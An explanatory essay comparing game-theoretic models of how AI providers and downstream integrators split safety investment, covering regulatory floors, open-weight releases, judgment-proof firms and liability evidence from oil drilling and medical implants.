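When *r*, *c₀* and *c₁* all equal 1 and the firms share revenue equally, the game can be solved most easily by starting with the integrator, which moves last. Each unit of safety it adds earns it 0.5. Its marginal cost is twice the amount it has added, so it stops at 0.25, where marginal cost also reaches 0.5. It adds this amount however much the provider has done. The provider knows this and, by the same calculation, also invests 0.25. Final safety is 0.50. Each firm receives 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625, for a payoff of 0.1875.

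Suppose the regulator then requires the integrator to reach 0.49 and asks nothing of the provider. The product was already safer than that, but the rule lets the provider stop investing altogether. The integrator would have to do all the work itself, at a cost of 0.2401. It would still comply rather than withdraw, because its half of the revenue is 0.245. The provider also gets 0.245 without investing anything, more than the 0.1875 it earned before. Safety falls to 0.49 and the integrator's payoff to almost zero.

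With equal sharing, any floor between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers final safety. A fall from 0.50 to 0.49 is tiny, but a floor of 0.38 would cut final safety by almost a quarter. Without a floor, the provider loses revenue if it neglects safety. The floor removes that loss because the law makes the integrator make up the shortfall.

The provider withdraws completely only if the firms keep their equal split. Laufer and colleagues also consider the case where the firms renegotiate to maximise their joint payoff after the regulator sets the floor of 0.49. The provider then receives a larger share of revenue, about 88%, and invests 0.245, nearly as much as before. Safety is still 0.49, and the integrator earns nothing.

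Next, suppose the regulator requires the provider to reach 0.5 and the integrator to reach 1. Each firm now has to add 0.5, which costs it 0.25. Revenue is 1, so each receives 0.5 and keeps 0.25. Safety has doubled, and both firms are better off than they were without regulation. The table adds two cases, calculated from the same formulas, in which the regulator sets a demanding floor for only one firm.

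| Floors | Provider adds | Integrator adds | Final safety | Provider's payoff | Integrator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Integrator 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| Integrator 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Provider 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Provider 0.5, integrator 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

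Holmstrom's team problem explains why firms can profit from floors that force them to spend more. Without floors, each firm ignores the half of the revenue from its work that goes to the other, so each invests half of what would be best for the two together. They could each promise to invest 0.5, but the integrator moves last and would gain by breaking its promise. The floors make both promises credible. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this could be why some companies openly ask for regulation.

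A strict minimum safety standard for the integrator alone also produces a safety level of 1, but the provider then does just enough to keep the integrator from leaving the deal and takes all the profit. Few firms would want to become integrators on those terms.

Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak floor on the integrator backfires if costs rise in roughly this way and the firms share revenue, however unequally. They found the same effect when they simulated a version in which the firms also invest in performance. The game's main weakness is its assumption that customers pay for safety. If they paid nothing for it, neither firm would do any safety work, so a floor could not reduce it. The safety scale also has no real units, so a regulator could not tell whether a proposed standard for medical chatbots was closer to 0.4 or to 1.

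### A game with competing integrators

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reaches a more reassuring conclusion about weak floors. Tsoy models a game in which one provider serves several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The provider invests in safety first. Each agency then negotiates its fee, invests in safety itself, and finally competes for customers.

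Both sides improve safety by collecting training data. Accidents cost an agency the following amount for each unit it sells:

*Accident cost = b / (k + n^ρ)^β*

In this formula, *k* is the agency's own safety data and *n* is the provider's. The exponent *ρ*, between 0 and 1, reflects that general data are less useful for the agency's particular task. The numbers *b* and *β* determine how costly accidents are and how quickly more data reduce them.

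Each agency has a target for total safety and adds enough to the provider's work to reach it. If the target is 100, the agency adds 40 when the provider's work counts for 60, and 30 when it counts for 70. A legal minimum at or below the target therefore changes nothing. A higher minimum makes the agencies do more and never makes the provider do less, but a very strict one could reduce profits so much that agencies stop using the AI model.

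Competition leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a safer agency has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals. But more competition also reduces each agency's profits and sales, which makes investing in safety less beneficial. Tsoy finds that total safety investment can fall as competition gets stronger.

The provider may invest too little because its work helps every agency, but it receives only part of the benefit, through fees. Suppose it can collect half of each agency's gain as a subscription fee, and *ρ* is 0.5. As long as the agencies still do some safety work of their own, the provider gathers only a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. The agencies would collectively gain by paying it to do more, but they negotiate separately and each would rather let the others pay.

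In that case the provider's neglect wastes money, because ten agencies each collect data that the provider could have collected once. The product is no less safe, because the agencies still top up to their target. But safety may suffer when a provider has so many customers that it ought to exceed their individual targets on everyone's behalf. Tsoy suggests a government could subsidise the provider's safety work and recover part of the cost by taxing the firms that benefit.

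### Why the two games disagree

Tsoy attributes the disagreement to Laufer and colleagues' cost formula and to their game's lack of competition and detailed bargaining. Competition is probably the least important of these, since each agency tops up to its target whatever its rivals spend.

Whether a weak legal safety floor lets the provider do less depends largely on whether each safety improvement costs the downstream firm more than the last. In Laufer and colleagues' game it does, so the integrator will not make up for a provider that does too little unless the law forces it to. A weak floor therefore gives the provider an opportunity to do less, because the integrator must make up the difference. In Tsoy's game, an agency can buy more safety data at a constant price and fills the gap even without a floor, so the floor gives the provider no new opportunity.

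The provider's incentive to invest also depends on whether the firms agree on payment before or after it invests. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the firms agree on their shares beforehand, and the provider keeps its share even if it then does nothing. In Tsoy's game, they negotiate fees afterwards, so a provider that has left most of the work to its customers has a less valuable product to sell and must accept lower fees.

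Tsoy's order is closer to the way developers sell hosted AI models, because an integrator can usually test a model before paying for it. Laufer and colleagues' order fits a long-term partnership in which a developer and, for example, a carmaker agree to share revenue before the developer builds anything. A regulator should worry most about its rules backfiring in such partnerships. Tsoy's bargaining is less realistic for small firms, which mostly pay published prices.

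Both games leave out the worst dangers. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that become rarer with more training data. A travel agency loses customers when its chatbot gives bad advice, so it has a reason to invest in safety. If someone used an AI model to attack a power grid, most victims would be strangers to both the provider and the integrator, and the damage could far exceed what either firm owned. Neither game supports leaving such risks to the market.

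### Free open releases

A developer that gives away an AI model's weights collects no fee that would reward its safety work. In Laufer and colleagues' game, this corresponds to a revenue share of zero for the provider. With the other parameters set to 1, the provider invests nothing, and the integrator, which keeps all the revenue, raises safety to 0.5 by itself. The product is as safe as it was when the firms shared revenue equally, but reaching that level costs twice as much.

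That result depends on safety work costing both firms the same. If the provider could do it at a quarter of the integrator's cost, a provider with half the revenue would invest 1 and final safety would be 1.25. Under a free release, final safety would still be 0.5. Many safety measures for AI models are probably cheaper for the provider, because it can train a model once to refuse dangerous requests, while every integrator would have to repeat that training.

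A weak minimum safety requirement for integrators cannot backfire here, because the provider was already contributing nothing. But any such requirement for the provider makes it withdraw, because it would have costs and no income. This is the simplest form of the open-source developers' objection to upstream liability.

Tsoy treats open weights mainly as an alternative that integrators can threaten to use when negotiating with a paid provider. The threat lowers the provider's fees without changing how much anyone invests in safety. If integrators actually switch to the free model, they still reach their own targets, but total safety is generally lower because nobody upstream is paid to go further.

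Developers that release free models often benefit in other ways. Google's income from apps and services gives it a commercial reason to keep Android reasonably safe, and an AI company may similarly use free weights to attract customers to its hosted models. A university or a group of volunteers usually has no such income. Integrators could pay for shared safety work through a foundation, but each would be tempted to wait for the others to contribute, as Tsoy's travel agencies are. Public money, or a membership fee that also buys something valuable such as early warning of faults, seems more dependable than voluntary contributions.

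### When the integrator cannot pay

In Tsoy's game, it makes no difference whether the law holds the provider or the integrators liable, as long as total liability stays the same. A provider that becomes liable for half the accidents charges higher fees. This version of the game assumes that everyone can pay and that the firms can agree on the integrators' safety spending as well as on the price, so the provider must be able to check that spending.

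*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines what happens when someone cannot pay in full for the harm they cause. A firm with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because it cannot lose more than it has. It will therefore take too little care, and it may enter a dangerous business that it would avoid if it had to pay for all the harm.

Suppose the five-person company with the fitness app owns €200,000 and could cause an injury costing €2 million. A €15,000 safety test would reduce the chance of the injury from 10% to 8%. The company should run the test, because it would prevent €40,000 of harm on average (2% of €2 million). But under strict liability, where the company must pay even if it was careful, the test saves it only 2% of €200,000, or €4,000, so it will skip the test.

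Under a negligence rule, the same company might run the test. If a court would regard the test as reasonable care, running it removes the company's liability. That saves 10% of €200,000, or €20,000, which is more than the test costs. Shavell shows that negligence rules generally have this advantage when firms are short of money. But a company with only €100,000 would save €10,000 and still skip the test. The European Union's product liability rules do not require victims to prove carelessness, which helps victims but gives firms that are short of money less reason to test.

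Poor firms also have little reason to buy insurance. If the firm with $30,000 insured itself for $100,000, 70% of its premium would cover losses it would never have paid. The law can make insurance compulsory. Shavell (2005) argues in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe how careful their customers are, though it may also shut out firms that have few assets but do useful work. An insurer could easily check whether the fitness company had run a standard test or left a safety filter on, but would find it much harder to check whether a tired employee was really reading the chatbot's answers before approving them.

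Another remedy is to make the provider pay what the integrator cannot. If the developer of the fitness app's AI model owed the missing €1.8 million, the test would save it an average of €36,000. It would then run the test itself or refuse customers who had not run it. This could work well for a hosted model, but a publisher of downloadable weights could neither refuse the app company nor check its tests.

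Pommey (2026), in *Optimal Structure of Penalties with Judgment-Proof Injurers*, confirms that the split matters when a firm may run out of money. If one party hires another that may be unable to pay penalties to take precautions on its behalf, a regulator that wants the fewest accidents should generally penalize only the party that did the hiring. Otherwise, a large company can leave dangerous work to a small one and escape most of the cost. Pommey cites evidence from 1990 that large firms did this deliberately. The rule would suit a bank that pays a tiny start-up to build its lending chatbot.

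A developer and an integrator that share profits are more like partners. For two partners who may both run out of money, Pommey finds that a nearly equal split works best, with the richer partner bearing somewhat more. If the regulator penalised one much more heavily, the partners could arrange for the other to hold the profits after an accident. An equal split left neither firm willing to act in the pharmacy example, but there the developer and the pharmacy each acted alone, whereas Pommey's partners can sign a contract to maximise their joint profit. The best division therefore depends partly on how closely the firms work together.

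### Evidence from oil wells and medical implants

Both AI games consist of equations and simulations, not observations of real companies, but some of the ideas behind them have been tested in practice in other industries.

In 2001 Texas began requiring oil and gas drillers to buy insurance for damage that they could not pay for themselves. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) used the change to measure how much bankruptcy protection had encouraged carelessness. Shavell's theory predicts that the law would affect small drillers most, because large ones already had plenty to lose. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), small drillers' violations of water protection rules fell noticeably, while large drillers' violations hardly changed. Many small drillers produced less, and those with the worst records left the market.

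This is good evidence for compulsory insurance, but Texan insurers could set premiums according to each driller's safety record, and AI insurers can't. A start-up with a new chatbot has no safety record, and any record it builds may be a poor guide once the provider changes the underlying model.

DuPont and other suppliers withdrew from the implant market after the Vitek lawsuits, which shows how suppliers' liability can affect the firms that buy from them. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared American patents on implants with patents on other medical devices, leaving out the jaw and breast implants that had caused the lawsuits. Implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others after 1990. American firms' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign firms, which could more easily buy materials elsewhere. The suppliers' own patents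 did not fall significantly, because implants were a small part of their business.

Patents measure invention, not safety, and some of the implants that nobody developed might have injured people. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo also found that lawsuits appear to lead medical device firms to develop safer devices. Liability seems most likely to do harm when a supplier could be sued over a risky product that earns it almost nothing. DuPont earned a few thousand dollars in total from the jaw implants and spent over $40 million defending itself.

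By contrast, a company that sells access to a hosted AI model gets a large part of its income from integrators' fees. It would probably respond to greater liability by raising prices or refusing a few dangerous uses, such as medical diagnosis.
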